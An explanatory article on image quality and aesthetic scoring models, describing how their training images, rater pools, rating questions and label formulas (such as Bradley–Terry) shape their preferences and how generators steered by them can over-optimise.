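# How training data and rating protocols shape what image quality models prefer

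## What image quality models are and how image generators use them

An image quality model is a program that gives a picture a numerical score, based on what it has learned from people's ratings. Image generators are programs that make pictures from a written description, called a prompt. Their developers use quality scores to choose the images a generator learns from, steer its output and grade the results. The choice of quality model affects how the pictures look. *IQA-Adapter* (Abud, Lavrushkin and colleagues, 2024) steered one generator, SDXL, with different quality models while keeping the prompt and the random seed fixed. Strong steering with TOPIQ, which scores technical quality, often made the pictures sharper. With the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor, which scores how much people are likely to enjoy an image, strong steering tended to make the colours more saturated.

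Saying that TOPIQ "prefers" sharp images means only that it gives them higher scores. People may value sharpness that much, or the raters may have been looking at blurry phone pictures with instructions to mark blur down. In the second case, the preference comes partly from how the ratings were collected.

### Three kinds of quality model

A technical quality model learns from ratings of defects. For KonIQ-10k, a widely used set of 10,073 rated photographs, Hosu, Lin and colleagues (2019) told crowd workers to consider noise, compression artefacts, blur, over-sharpening, wrong exposure and over-saturation, among other faults. The trained model gives each image one score. Some technical models also need the undamaged original, and measure how much the damaged copy differs from it. They are of little use for judging generators, because a newly generated picture has no original. Researchers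 call this work image quality assessment.

An aesthetic model also takes only an image as input and outputs one score, but it is trained on ratings of how much people like pictures, so its score reflects composition and colour harmony as well as faults. This field is called image aesthetic assessment. Its best-known model, the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor, has had a large influence on open image generators.

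A preference model learns from people's choices among images that generators made for a prompt. It takes in both the prompt and the image, and again returns a single number. Examples that come up often are PickScore, HPSv2 and ImageReward. The datasets can be very large. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) trained a preference model on around 5 million pairwise votes over images from more than 100 generators. Although the model reads the prompt, the paper does not rely on it to check whether the picture shows what the prompt asked for. It treats the preference score as a measure of overall visual appeal, and adds separate scores for requested content that is missing and unrequested content that is present.

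The three kinds differ mostly in the ratings they are trained on. Abud and colleagues list versions of TOPIQ trained on KonIQ-10k and on AVA, a collection of about 250,000 images with aesthetic ratings. A second network, MUSIQ, also exists in both versions. The same design becomes a technical model or an aesthetic one depending on who gave the ratings it learns to reproduce and what question they were asked.

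### How a model learns to score

The usual label for a technical or aesthetic model is the mean opinion score (MOS), the average of the ratings an image received. Hosu and colleagues used a five-point scale from bad (1) to excellent (5) and collected at least 120 ratings for each photograph. Averaging removes much of the random variation in ratings, but it also hides disagreement. An image that 60 people rate 1 and 60 people rate 5 gets a MOS of 3, the same as an image that all 120 people rate 3.

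Training then needs an encoder, a scoring head and a loss. The encoder is a large network that turns the image into a list of numbers describing its content. A few thousand rated images are too few to train an encoder from scratch, so developers almost always start with one already trained on another task with a much larger collection. The head is a small network that turns the encoder's numbers into a score. The loss is a formula for how wrong the score is, and training adjusts the head, and often the encoder, to reduce the loss.

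KonCept512, a model that Hosu and colleagues trained on their own data, has an encoder first trained to recognise objects in photographs and a three-layer head with a single output. Its loss is the squared difference (q − q̂)² between the image's MOS, q, and the predicted score, q̂. Adjusting the encoder improved the predictions considerably. The full model's rank correlation with human ratings (explained below) was 0.921, compared with at most 0.788 when the researchers left the encoder unchanged and trained only a head on top of it.

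Many newer models start from CLIP, a network trained to match images with their captions. In *Don't Judge Before You CLIP*, Zalcher, Wasserman and colleagues (2025) added a small head to CLIP's image encoder and trained under 3 million parameters in total, including some in the encoder's attention layers. Their loss is ½(1 − r), where r is the linear correlation between predicted and human scores within a batch of images. The model outperformed specialised models on six of seven rating datasets. Zalcher and colleagues attribute CLIP's strength at this task to its human-written captions, which convey sentiment and taste as well as description. This is a reasonable conjecture. If it is right, a quality model can have preferences before it is trained on any ratings, and some of its preferences will come from the people who wrote captions on the web.

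Preference models can't be trained to predict a MOS, because their raters only picked the image they preferred. They commonly use the Bradley–Terry model instead, which takes the probability that image A beats image B to be σ(s(A) − s(B)), where s is the model's score and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training raises the probability that the model assigns to the raters' choices. Only differences between scores matter in this formula, so a preference score of 20 means nothing by itself.

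### What a high correlation leaves open

Researchers judge a quality model by how well its scores agree with the human ones on images held back from training. Two measures dominate, both running from −1 to 1:

- SRCC, Spearman's rank correlation (also written SROCC), measures how far the model puts the images in the same order as people do.
- PLCC, Pearson's linear correlation, measures how close the model's scores and the human scores come to lying on a straight line.

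Researchers commonly pass the model's scores through a fitted S-shaped curve before computing PLCC, as *Q-Hawkeye* (2026) notes, so that a harmless difference in scale does not count against the model. Hosu and colleagues compared KonCept512's SRCC of 0.921 with the agreement that small groups of raters reach, and found that the model did about as well as the average of nine people's votes per image.

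That result is impressive, but it only shows how well the model does on KonIQ-10k. The 2,015 test images came from the same collection as the training images, and the same workers rated both sets under the same instructions. Any quirk those workers shared would also be in the test labels, so a model that reproduced it would score higher.

Image quality models can score much lower on a dataset they weren't trained on. KonCept512's SRCC fell from 0.921 to 0.825 when it was tested on LIVE in the Wild, a set of 1,169 mobile-camera photographs. Hosu and colleagues suspect this happened because the set contains photographs that were squeezed or stretched to a new shape, a defect that was rare in the model's training data. Zalcher and colleagues found similar drops. Their model reached 0.945 on KonIQ-10k's test images after training on KonIQ-10k, but only 0.812 on KonIQ-10k after training on FLIVE.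 A lack of data probably doesn't explain the difference, since FLIVE is about four times as large as KonIQ-10k.

For some datasets, a model's score can be inflated even when it is tested on the same dataset it was trained on. KADID-10k, for example, consists of 10,125 damaged versions of 81 photographs. *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of a Multi-Stream Vision-Language Framework for Blind Image Quality Assessment* (2026) points out that splitting such a set at random puts versions of the same photograph in both the training and the test part, so the test no longer measures performance on unfamiliar content. KonIQ-10k doesn't have this problem because every image in it is a separate photograph.

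A correlation also summarizes a whole test set in one number, so it doesn't show which image features earned high scores. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (2026) tested one such feature directly. Scores from PickScore and three other preference models rose with the attractiveness of the face in the picture, and changing the caption did not remove the effect. An SRCC would not have revealed this bias. If the raters also preferred attractive faces, the bias would have raised the models' agreement with them.

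A quality model that agrees closely with human ratings may not be a good objective for training a generator. In 2020, *Comparison of Image Quality Models for Optimization of Image Processing Systems* described the use of quality models as training objectives as relatively little studied; the standard test was agreement with existing ratings. In *The Unanticipated Asymmetry Between Perceptual Optimization and Assessment*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a network to enlarge low-resolution pictures, using six different measures of similarity to the original as its objective. They found no consistent link between a measure's SRCC (its rank correlation with human ratings) and the quality of the pictures it led to. One of the six measures used a network with random weights and ranked last on every rating benchmark. As the sole objective, it still gave better pictures (57.99 on an averaged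 quality scale) than measures built on two trained networks, ResNet-50 (54.37) and CLIP (42.04).

This evidence has limits. The measures all compared an output with an original, and a text-to-image generator has no original to compare with. Other quality models, not people, judged the final pictures. The random network also lost its advantage when the researchers added an adversarial loss, in which a second network penalises unrealistic output. Still, the result makes it hard to assume that the model at the top of a benchmark is automatically the best one to optimise.

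### How a generator makes an image, and where the score comes in

Most of the generators discussed here are diffusion models, which make images by removing noise. During training, the developer takes a captioned image, adds a random amount of noise, and has the network predict that noise from the noisy image and the caption. The loss is the squared difference between the true and predicted noise. To make a new image, the program starts from pure noise, then repeatedly has the network predict the remaining noise and subtracts part of that prediction. Abud and colleagues used 35 steps. The network uses the prompt at every step, which steers the image towards what the prompt describes. In SDXL and similar systems, both training and generation use a compressed version of the image, called the latent, and a decoder turns the final latent into pixels. The seed fixes the random numbers, and therefore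 the starting noise, so holding the prompt and seed constant allows a fair comparison between two quality models.

A quality model can change what comes out of this process in four ways, collectively called steering here.

- Filtering the training data. The developer scores a large collection and keeps only the images above a threshold, so the generator never sees the rest. Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, describe how the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor cut LAION-5B, with its 5.86 billion image–text pairs, to about 1.2 billion English-captioned ones scoring at least 4.5 and about 625,000 scoring at least 6.5; the earliest versions of Stable Diffusion trained on data selected in this way.
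- Conditioning on a score. The generator receives each training image's score as an extra input beside the caption, and the user later asks for a high one. Abud and colleagues added this ability to a finished generator, while *MIRO* (2025) built it in from the start with seven different scores (and with flow matching, a close relative of diffusion).
- Guiding sampling by the score's gradient. While the image is taking shape, the program works out which small change would raise the score most and nudges the image that way. The generator's weights stay as they were.
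- Training on the score. The generator makes images, the quality model scores them, and training changes the generator's weights so that high-scoring images become more likely. In this role the quality model is a reward model; *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026) includes experiments of this kind on the generators Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and SANA.

With filtering and conditioning, the quality model scores only images that already exist. Abud and colleagues point out that conditioning could therefore use people's ratings instead of a model, given enough of them. Gradient guidance and training on the score are riskier because they search for new images that score well, and some of those images may do so only because of the quality model's mistakes. When Abud and colleagues guided SDXL by gradient, the targeted score went up while most other quality models'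 scores generally did not, and strong guidance left visible patterns such as grids in the images. Pushing a score past the point where people see any improvement is usually called over-optimisation.

*Gradient Preconditioning for Efficient and Reliable Reward-Guided Generation* (2026) presents a method that adjusts the latent to raise a chosen score. Earlier methods raised the LAION aesthetic score from 6 to at most 7.5, and the new one reached about 9. For comparison, the strictest threshold used to filter LAION-5B was 6.5.

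Developers also evaluate finished generators with quality models, a use that *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026) lists alongside filtering and fine-tuning. A developer who steers a generator with one quality model and then evaluates it with the same model, or with one trained on similar ratings, learns little about whether people would like the pictures more.

The generator also affects the result. *Follow-Your-Preference* (2025) describes using the same preference model, HPSv2, to train two systems that fill in missing parts of pictures. BrushNet produced glaring light, fussy detail and unnaturally vivid colour, while FLUX.1 Fill gave pleasing results.

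When a generator steered by a quality model produces a picture that is too vivid, the cause could lie in any of several steps. The good images in the training data may have happened to be colourful. The raters may have liked strong colour, or the question may have encouraged them to reward it. Turning their answers into labels may have hidden the views of those who disagreed. The quality model may have learned to use saturation as a shortcut for whatever the raters were really responding to, and the generator may have exaggerated a mild preference into a strong one. The score alone can't show which step introduced the vividness.

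## Choosing the images and the people who rate them

Training makes a quality model's scores vary with people's scores, so the model can learn only from differences among the rated images. If a property is the same in every image, the ratings contain no information about it. If two properties always change together, statisticians call them confounded, and the ratings show that people care about the combination but not which of the two matters to them.

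Suppose a developer collects 100 portraits. Fifty come from a professional studio and are sharp and well lit. The other fifty are phone snapshots, blurred and badly lit. Raters give the studio portraits an average of 4.5 out of 5 and the snapshots an average of 2. The developer then fits a very simple quality model:

score = a + b × sharp + c × lit

Here "sharp" and "lit" are 1 if a portrait has the property and 0 if it doesn't. The snapshots fix a at 2. The studio portraits require b + c = 2.5, and any split of the 2.5 between b and c fits the ratings perfectly. Suppose people care mostly about lighting, so that the true values are b = 0.5 and c = 2. The three models below all make no error on the 100 portraits, but they predict different ratings for portraits of a kind that the developer didn't collect.

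| Model | Score if sharp but badly lit | Score if blurred but well lit |
|---|---|---|
| Only sharpness counts (b = 2.5, c = 0) | 4.5 | 2.0 |
| Only lighting counts (b = 0, c = 2.5) | 2.0 | 4.5 |
| What people value (b = 0.5, c = 2) | 2.5 | 4.0 |

Test images held back from the same collection can't reveal the mistake, because they too are either both sharp and well lit or neither sharp nor well lit. A generator trained to score well on the sharpness-only model could gain the full 2.5 points by sharpening its pictures without improving the lighting.

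More raters wouldn't help either. They would make the averages of 4.5 and 2 more precise, but wouldn't show how the difference divides between b and c. The developer needs different images, such as ten studio portraits with blur added. If raters gave those an average of 4, b would have to be 0.5 and c would have to be 2.

Two properties, such as sharpness and lighting, are rarely perfectly correlated in real collections, but a strong correlation still makes their effects hard to separate. In a linear regression on two properties, the variance of each estimated weight is proportional to 1/(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between them. At ρ = 0.95 this factor is about 10, so the developer needs roughly ten times as many images to separate sharpness from lighting as they would if the two were uncorrelated.

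A property that never varies in the training images is a simpler case. Suppose the formula also had a term d × malformed, for hands with too many fingers. None of the 100 portraits has such a hand, so the term is always zero, d never affects the loss, and training leaves it at its starting value. A neural network has no separate weight for malformed hands, but its response to them will similarly depend on its earlier training and on whatever rated images they resemble. This matters for generators because, as Wang, Duan and colleagues (2024) point out in *Quality Assessment for AI Generated Images with Instruction Tuning*, generated images have faults of their own, such as unreal structures and parts that don't belong together, while ordinary photographs mostly suffer from noise, blur and compression.

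### What different collections of images can teach

Researchers have long removed part of the confounding by taking clean photographs and damaging copies of each in known ways. LIVE, from 2006, has 29 clean photographs and 779 damaged copies. *Multidimensional Observer Model and Perceptual Dimensions of Human Image Quality Assessment* (2026) lists LIVE's five kinds of damage: JPEG compression, JPEG2000 compression, white noise, Gaussian blur and simulated transmission errors. KADID-10k is more systematic. According to Abud and colleagues, each of its 81 photographs appears with 25 kinds of damage at five strengths. The subject, lighting and composition are the same across a photograph's 125 copies, so apart from noise in the ratings, only the damage can explain why one copy scores lower than another.

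The drawback is a narrow range of scenes, because ratings of 81 photographs can teach a model very little about which subjects or light people like. Hosu and colleagues add that photographs on the internet usually combine several faults, and that some, such as missed focus or the blur of a moving object, are hard to imitate on a clean picture.

Even a model that only has to judge damage needs to see many scenes to learn where damage is visible. In *From Patches to Pictures (PaQ-2-PiQ)* (2019), Ying, Niu and colleagues show two photographs compressed with identical settings, and one looks almost unharmed while the other looks unacceptable. Noise of uniform strength is also easier to see in some parts of a picture than in others.

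KonIQ-10k, SPAQ and FLIVE use photographs with the faults they already had. SPAQ consists of smartphone pictures. For KonIQ-10k, Hosu and colleagues started from about ten million records in a public collection and cut them to one million with varied content. They then chose images that fairly evenly covered the kinds of content and the ranges of brightness, colourfulness, contrast, sharpness and three other measures. A random sample would have contained few images with unusual values, and therefore few with severe faults.

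Covering each property evenly doesn't separate the properties from one another, however. Of the 100 invented portraits, fifty are sharp and fifty blurred, and fifty are well lit and fifty badly lit, yet sharpness and lighting are still completely confounded. A developer who wants to know whether a model can tell two properties apart has to look at how those properties vary together in the images.

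Hosu and colleagues also removed images more than three standard deviations from the average on any measure, because they learned little from overly dark, bright or colourful pictures. That is reasonable for a dataset of ordinary photographs, but it leaves a model trained on KonIQ-10k with no ratings of the most extreme colours. A generator steered towards a high score may well produce those colours, and the model's scores for them would be extrapolations.

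One of their early trials shows how easily factors other than technical quality can affect a technical rating. When the researchers cropped photographs to the centre, some crops cut off faces, and people rated the quality of these crops lower than that of the whole pictures. The team then wrote a cropping method that keeps faces in the frame.

Ying and colleagues wanted FLIVE to be realistic rather than evenly spread. They chose about 40,000 pictures whose distributions of brightness, colourfulness, contrast, detail, size and number of faces matched those of 15 million pictures from a social media site. They didn't use an existing quality model to select pictures, because its biases could have entered the data. They also cut three patches from each picture, which people rated separately.

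Most pictures on social media are reasonably good, so FLIVE's scores lie closer together than KonIQ-10k's. FLIVE's raters also agreed with each other much less. When Ying and colleagues split the raters randomly into two halves, the average scores from each half had a linear correlation of 0.48. The same test on KonIQ-10k gave a rank correlation of 0.973.

Part of the gap comes from the number of ratings. FLIVE has about 24 usable ratings per picture, so each half has about 12, compared with about 58 for KonIQ-10k. The Spearman–Brown formula, which predicts how agreement grows with the number of raters, suggests that the correlation between FLIVE's halves would reach only about 0.8 even with 58 ratings in each. This estimate is rough, but it suggests that the number of ratings doesn't explain the whole gap. FLIVE's pictures may also differ less in quality, or its raters may have been less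 careful or had more varied tastes, and the correlation can't separate these causes. Whatever the cause, a FLIVE label contains less information about the picture. This may be one reason why the model of Zalcher and colleagues did worse on KonIQ-10k after training on FLIVE, even though FLIVE is larger.

Sampling images evenly across the quality range gives a model clear examples of bad and good. But a modern generator rarely makes pictures as bad as the worst of these, and a model used to steer it has to rank pictures that are all fairly good. FLIVE is closer to that task, and the low agreement among its raters suggests that the task may need many ratings.

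Restoration networks, which remove noise or enlarge small pictures, introduce other faults. Some are generative adversarial networks (GANs), trained with the kind of adversarial loss described earlier, and these can add texture that looks natural but differs from the original. For *PIPAL*, Gu, Cai and colleagues (2020) collected 250 crops of textured areas, with 116 damaged or restored versions of each, including the output of 19 GAN-based algorithms. They excluded severe damage so that the artificially damaged versions would be comparable with the restored ones.

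Existing quality measures did poorly on PIPAL's images. The best, PieAPP, had an SRCC of about 0.71, compared with about 0.90 on TID2013, an older set of artificially damaged photographs. FSIM, a formula that compares a picture with its original, reached 0.738 on enlargements from networks designed for low pixel error but only 0.409 on enlargements from GANs. Gu and colleagues suspect that small shifts in texture partly explain the poor results. People tend to overlook these shifts, but most measures compare matching positions and count them as damage. Making one measure, LPIPS, less sensitive to shifts raised its SRCC on GAN output only from 0.486 to 0.514, so shifts probably explain a small part of the problem.

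The rating question had changed along with the images, which complicates the comparison. PIPAL's raters saw the original and chose which of two versions differed less from it. PI, a measure computed from the finished picture alone, fell from 0.571 on the low-pixel-error enlargements to 0.019 on those from GANs. But PI was not meant to measure likeness to an original, and the longer version of the paper, *Image Quality Assessment for Perceptual Image Restoration* (2020), calls it unfair to compare PI directly with measures that use the original.

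The table below compares the six datasets.

| Dataset | Rated images | Source of the images | Raters | Ratings | What the raters judged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIVE | 779 | 29 clean photographs, damaged artificially | Laboratory viewers, 20–29 per session | About 23 per image | Quality, on a continuous scale |
| KADID-10k | 10,125 | 81 clean photographs, damaged artificially | Crowd workers | 303,750 (30 per image) | Overall quality |
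| KonIQ-10k | 10,073 | Public online photographs | 1,459 crowd workers | About 1.2 million (at least 120 per image) | Technical quality, from 1 to 5 |
| SPAQ | 11,125 | Smartphone photographs | – | 55,625 (doubtful) | Overall quality |
| FLIVE | 39,810 pictures and 119,430 patches | Existing public photo datasets | 7,865 crowd workers | 950,574 on pictures, 2,981,136 on patches | Quality of the picture or patch |
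| PIPAL | About 29,000 | 250 crops of clean photographs, damaged or restored | More than 500 professional annotators and volunteers | 1.13 million choices | Which of two versions differs less from the original |

The figures for KonIQ-10k, FLIVE and PIPAL come from the papers that introduced them. The LIVE figures come from *Multidimensional Observer Model* and from Hosu and colleagues. The KADID-10k and SPAQ figures come from comparisons by Hosu and colleagues and by Wang and colleagues. The SPAQ total of 55,625 is exactly five per image, so Wang and colleagues may have counted something other than individual quality ratings.

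### DISRQAD: old measures on new images

*DISRQAD* (Kukuzei, Borisov and colleagues, 2026) extends the PIPAL comparison to diffusion models. It studies super-resolution, the task of enlarging a small picture and filling in the missing detail. The researchers shrank clean photographs by a factor of two or four and added blur, noise or JPEG compression to some of the copies. They then enlarged the copies with ten diffusion methods and four older ones. From more than a million outputs, they selected 10,000 diffusion images and 4,000 non-diffusion images for rating.

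More than 80 people gave 205,578 ratings, at least 13 per image, on a five-step scale from very poor to excellent. They saw the enlarged picture without the original or the small input. The researchers then tested 51 configurations of existing quality measures, including simple formulas and large trained networks. Of the 51 configurations, 21 used the original photograph.

The median SRCC with the human scores was 0.65 on non-diffusion images and 0.27 on diffusion images. Q-Align, the best measure on the non-diffusion images, fell from 0.813 to 0.415. Only two of the 51 measures did better on diffusion images, and both had almost no agreement or negative agreement with the human scores on non-diffusion images. A developer who had checked a measure on the older, non-diffusion enlargements would have had little idea how it would do on the newer diffusion ones.

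Missing training images can't be the only explanation, because PSNR, a fixed formula based on pixel error, has no training data and still fell from 0.630 to 0.257. A narrow choice of images could have shaped the formulas as well as the trained models, since researchers developed and tested many such formulas on older kinds of damage. Measures that use the original could also disagree with the raters, who never saw it and could give a high score to an attractive picture with invented detail that such a measure would score lower. This doesn't explain why measures that use only the output, such as Q-Align, fell as well.

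The diffusion images may also have been closer together in quality. If most pictures in a group are about equally good, small errors in the ratings change their order, and every measure's correlation falls. Kukuzei and colleagues don't compare the spread of human scores in the two groups, so the size of this effect is unknown. They ran a pilot on 50 images to test the number of ratings, and averages of 13 ratings had an SRCC of 0.983 with averages of at least 20. But they chose the pilot images to cover a range of quality levels, and averages of 13 ratings may be less reliable for images closer in quality.

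The results also differ a lot between diffusion methods. Q-Align's SRCC was 0.714 on images from PassionSR and 0.178 on images from DiT4SR. Knowing that a rating dataset includes diffusion images is therefore not enough to tell whether it covers a given generator.

A better test of the coverage explanation is to train the measures on the missing kind of image and see whether they recover. Kukuzei and colleagues trained ten measures further on SRIQA-Bench, a separate set of 1,100 images that includes diffusion enlargements. The version of TOPIQ that compares each image with its original improved from 0.397 to 0.436 on diffusion images but dropped from 0.811 to 0.694 on the others. Q-ReAlign-mini, a small vision-language model, improved from 0.341 to 0.450, while LIQE fell from 0.279 to about zero. Performance also dropped significantly on datasets of ordinary photographs and artificially damaged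 images, including KonIQ-10k, KADID-10k and SPAQ.

More suitable images helped some measures, though none came close to its usual performance on older enlargements. The added set was small, and its labels came from choices between pairs instead of ratings on a scale, so the experiment can't show how much of the gap a large, well-matched collection would close. It does show that replacing one narrow collection with another is risky. A compressed version of Q-ReAlign-mini, trained on a mix of ordinary rated images and the new ones, did best on diffusion images, at 0.496, and kept an SRCC of 0.729 on non-diffusion images.

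DISRQAD covers image enlargement, where the small input image largely determines what the output should contain. A text-to-image generator has more freedom, so its outputs can differ more from the images a quality model was trained on. That is a reason to expect similar problems in text-to-image generation, but DISRQAD doesn't measure them.

### Who does the rating

Laboratory studies give researchers the most control over how people see the images. Wang and colleagues trained 76 graduate students with examples, then had them rate 2,400 generated pictures in normal indoor light, about 60 cm from the same kind of monitor. Hosu and colleagues note that such studies produce very consistent opinions but cost too much for large collections. However, graduate students at one university may agree partly because they are alike, which would make their average rating less useful to developers who want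 to know what other people think.

Paid crowds are cheaper and larger, but some workers click without looking, so researchers screen them, and the choice of screen affects whose opinions remain. For KonIQ-10k, 11 freelance photographers first rated a set of test images. Crowd workers had to give acceptable answers on at least 70% of the test questions, both in an opening quiz and in hidden checks later. Hosu and colleagues then removed workers whose ratings correlated poorly with the crowd average or who kept clicking the same answer. Of the 2,302 people who started, 1,459 remained.

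Ying and colleagues tested workers differently for FLIVE, repeating five images in each session and rejecting workers who rated them inconsistently or gave the same score to more than half of the images. A careful worker with unusual taste could pass this test and still fail the one for KonIQ-10k, which required agreement with photographers and with other workers. The KonIQ-10k procedure probably removed more of the careless ratings, but may also have removed some honest disagreement. Hosu and colleagues partly allowed for this by accepting up to three of the five answers on each test question.

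For DISRQAD, nine experts rated 20 images, and the researchers dropped the five on which the experts disagreed most. They built the raters' training and control questions from the other 15. A rater who fails these questions is more likely to be careless than to have different taste.

Hobbyists will often rate images without pay. AVA's aesthetic ratings come from members of a photography contest site and average about 210 per picture, based on the total that Wang and colleagues list. Simulacra Aesthetic Captions relied on users of image generators. In both cases the raters selected themselves, and the pictures came from the same community. The confounding described earlier therefore involves people as well as images, because nobody knows how other people would have rated the same pictures.

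The best direct evidence on how the groups differ comes from 187 of KonIQ-10k's test images, each rated by all 11 photographers and at least 592 crowd workers. After adjusting for the photographers' wider use of the scale, Hosu and colleagues found that the crowd's average fell within two standard deviations of the photographers' average on 137 images, or 73%. Of the other 50, the crowd rated 27 lower than the photographers did, and 11 of those 27 had a shallow depth of field, with a sharp subject in front of a blurred background. Crowd workers tended to treat the blur as a fault, while the photographers saw it as a deliberate effect that didn't reduce the quality.

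A larger crowd wouldn't remove this difference. As Hosu and colleagues averaged more crowd ratings per image, up to 120, the typical distance from the photographers' scores levelled off at 11.35 points on a 100-point scale. Some of that distance comes from random variation among the 11 photographers, since resampling them moved their average by about 6.63 points. The real disagreement may be larger than these figures, because workers had to match answers based on the same photographers' scores to stay in the study.

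This means that a generator steered by a model trained on crowd ratings might lose its blurred backgrounds even if the model had learned its labels perfectly, while one steered by a model trained on the photographers' ratings might keep them. Eleven photographers are too few to show what photographers in general prefer, and the finding about depth of field comes from what the researchers described as a preliminary inspection of 11 images. Still, the finding is specific enough to check in a new dataset by having both groups rate the same portraits with sharp and blurred backgrounds.

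## Setting the rating question and turning answers into labels

Ratings depend on the question and the form of the answer, as well as on the images and the raters. Someone who gives a picture 6 out of 10 may still choose it over one they gave a 7 an hour earlier. The developer also has to pick a formula for turning the answers into labels, and that formula can discard something the raters expressed or add a preference that none of them had.

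### Scoring, choosing and ranking

Raters can score one image, choose the better of two, or rank several. Suppose a rater likes image A very much, image B almost as much, and image C hardly at all.

Scores of 9, 8 and 2 would show both the small gap and the large one. But each rater needs their own idea of what an 8 looks like, which varies between people and can change during a session. The *ERNIE-Image Technical Report* (2026), which describes Baidu's image generator and the aesthetic model that selected its training images, calls this change score drift and gives it as the reason for not collecting scores.

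Developers can partly correct for differences between raters. For the AIGCIQA2023+ dataset, Wang and colleagues had students rate generated pictures from 0 to 5. They subtracted each student's average from that student's ratings and divided by the student's standard deviation. They then rescaled the results to 0–100 and averaged them across students. If one student gives three pictures 4, 4.5 and 5 while another gives them 1, 2 and 3, both sets become 33, 50 and 67 before averaging. This removes differences in strictness, but it would also remove a real difference if the more generous student enjoyed the pictures more. The method also assumes that everyone rated a similar mix of pictures, because it would raise the ratings of an unusually bad batch to the same average as any other.

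Choosing between two pictures, as PIPAL's raters did, is easier because the rater needs no scale. The answers for the three pictures would be A over B, A over C and B over C, which don't show that C is far behind. They also don't show whether any picture is good, because three terrible pictures could be ranked the same way. The number of possible pairs grows quickly too, from 45 for ten images to 499,500 for a thousand.

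A ranking of ten images implies an answer for all 45 pairs. Wang and colleagues describe splitting rankings into these pairs so that a model can learn from them as if they were separate choices. Here too, the labels don't record how far apart the images are. The 45 implied answers are also less informative than 45 separate ones, because one careless placement can affect up to nine of them.

### Deriving scores from choices

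Many people's choices can show the size of a gap between two images, which one person's choices don't show. If 55 of 100 people prefer A to B and 95 of 100 prefer B to C, then B is probably closer to A than to C. The Bradley–Terry model, which most preference models use in their loss, expresses this relationship as a formula.

Suppose each image a has an underlying appeal r(a). On any one occasion, a rater's impression of it is r(a) plus some noise n(a), which covers mood, attention and personal taste. The rater picks a over b when

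r(a) + n(a) > r(b) + n(b)

which is the same as

n(b) − n(a) < r(a) − r(b)

The probability of this depends on how the difference in noise is distributed. Bradley–Terry assumes a logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve with slightly heavier tails than the normal one. The probability that a logistic variable falls below x is σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)), so

P(a beats b) = σ(r(a) − r(b))

Solving for the gap gives

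r(a) − r(b) = ln(P/(1 − P))

A 70% preference is therefore a gap of ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. In the example with A, B and C, the 55% preference for A over B gives a gap of 0.20, and the 95% preference for B over C gives a gap of 2.94. If C's score is set to 0, B scores 2.94 and A scores 3.14.

If image a wins 7 of 10 comparisons with image b and its score is higher by d, the training loss (the negative log probability of those choices) is −7 ln σ(d) − 3 ln σ(−d). The slope of the loss is 10σ(d) − 7, which is zero when σ(d) = 0.7, so the fitted model predicts the same share of wins as in the data.

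The gap between two images' fitted scores measures how reliably one wins, not how much more people like it. If every rater finds *a* slightly better than *b*, *a* wins every time and the fitted gap grows without limit. A gap of 0.85 could come from raters who all waver between the two images and pick *a* 70% of the time, or from a group in which 70% strongly prefer *a* and 30% strongly prefer *b*.

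Scoring all images on a single scale also forces the predicted choices to be consistent. If A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that A beats C about 84% of the time. Groups of raters with different tastes can break this rule. Suppose a third of raters rank the images A, B, C, a third rank them B, C, A, and a third rank them C, A, B. Then two-thirds prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. The fitted model gives all three images the same score and predicts a 50% chance for every pair, even though every rater had a definite order.

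Another limit matters for text-to-image generators. Preference models usually learn from pairs of images that share a prompt, and the loss that Wang and colleagues give for choices has this form. Write r(p, a) for the score of image a with prompt p, and add a constant c(p) to the score of every image made for that prompt. The constant cancels:

[r(p, a) + c(p)] − [r(p, b) + c(p)] = r(p, a) − r(p, b)

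Suppose raters only compare pictures made from the same prompt, and a model gives two pictures of a cat on a sofa scores of 2 and 1, and two pictures of a burning city scores of 0 and −1. Adding 5 to both burning city scores would put those pictures above the cats without changing the predicted choice within either pair. The comparisons therefore can't show whether the better cat picture is better than the better burning city picture. A trained network will still rank all four pictures, but the order across prompts comes from its earlier training and the way it generalises.

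This does no harm when a developer compares two generators on the same prompts, because each constant enters both averages and cancels. But if a developer uses one threshold to filter images with many different captions, the filter may favour some subjects for reasons unrelated to the raters' choices. Making scores comparable across prompts requires some raters to compare images made for different prompts, or to score images individually.

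### AVA and the contests behind its votes

Individual scores don't always solve this problem. The AVA collection (Murray, Marchesotti and Perronnin, 2012) contains scores from 1 to 10, but its pictures and scores come from contests on DPChallenge, a site where photographers enter pictures in themed challenges and vote on one another's work. According to *Discovering beautiful attributes for aesthetic image analysis* (2014), each picture received between 78 and 549 votes and belongs to one challenge, which has a title and a short description. *A Survey on Image Aesthetic Assessment* (2021) counts 963 challenges.

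Taylor and colleagues point out that voters judge how good a picture is for its theme. The site awards prizes by the average vote within a challenge, so votes are comparable only within a theme. They also cite Murray and colleagues' finding that pictures in challenges about negative emotions, such as fear, tended to get lower scores.

The invented averages below show what this can do to a quality model. Assume that the photographs in the two challenges are equally skilful.

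| Photograph | "Fear" challenge | "Spring" challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| Middle | 5.0 | 6.0 |
| Best | 6.0 | 7.0 |

A developer pools all six averages and fits the formula score = a + b × fearful, where "fearful" is 1 for pictures in the "Fear" challenge and 0 for the others. The spring pictures give a = 6 and the fearful ones then give b = −1, so the model subtracts a point from any fearful picture. A filter that keeps pictures with an average of at least 6 would keep two of the spring pictures but only the winner of the "Fear" challenge. A generator trained to score well on the model could gain a point by making a frightening scene more cheerful, even if the prompt asked for a frightening one.

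Subtracting each challenge's average turns both columns into −1, 0 and 1, and b becomes 0. But this correction works only if the two challenges attracted equally good photographs. If the fearful photographs were worse, subtracting the average would hide that. Voters may also have recognised the skill and still disliked looking at something frightening. The lost point would then reflect a real reaction, though a developer may not want a quality model to include it.

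We can't separate these explanations using the votes, because each picture appears in only one challenge. New raters could help by comparing pictures from both challenges without knowing the themes. *Aesthetics Without Semantics* (2025) makes a similar criticism of contest datasets in general, calling the titles and themes a strong confounding factor when predicting aesthetic ratings from what is visible in an image.

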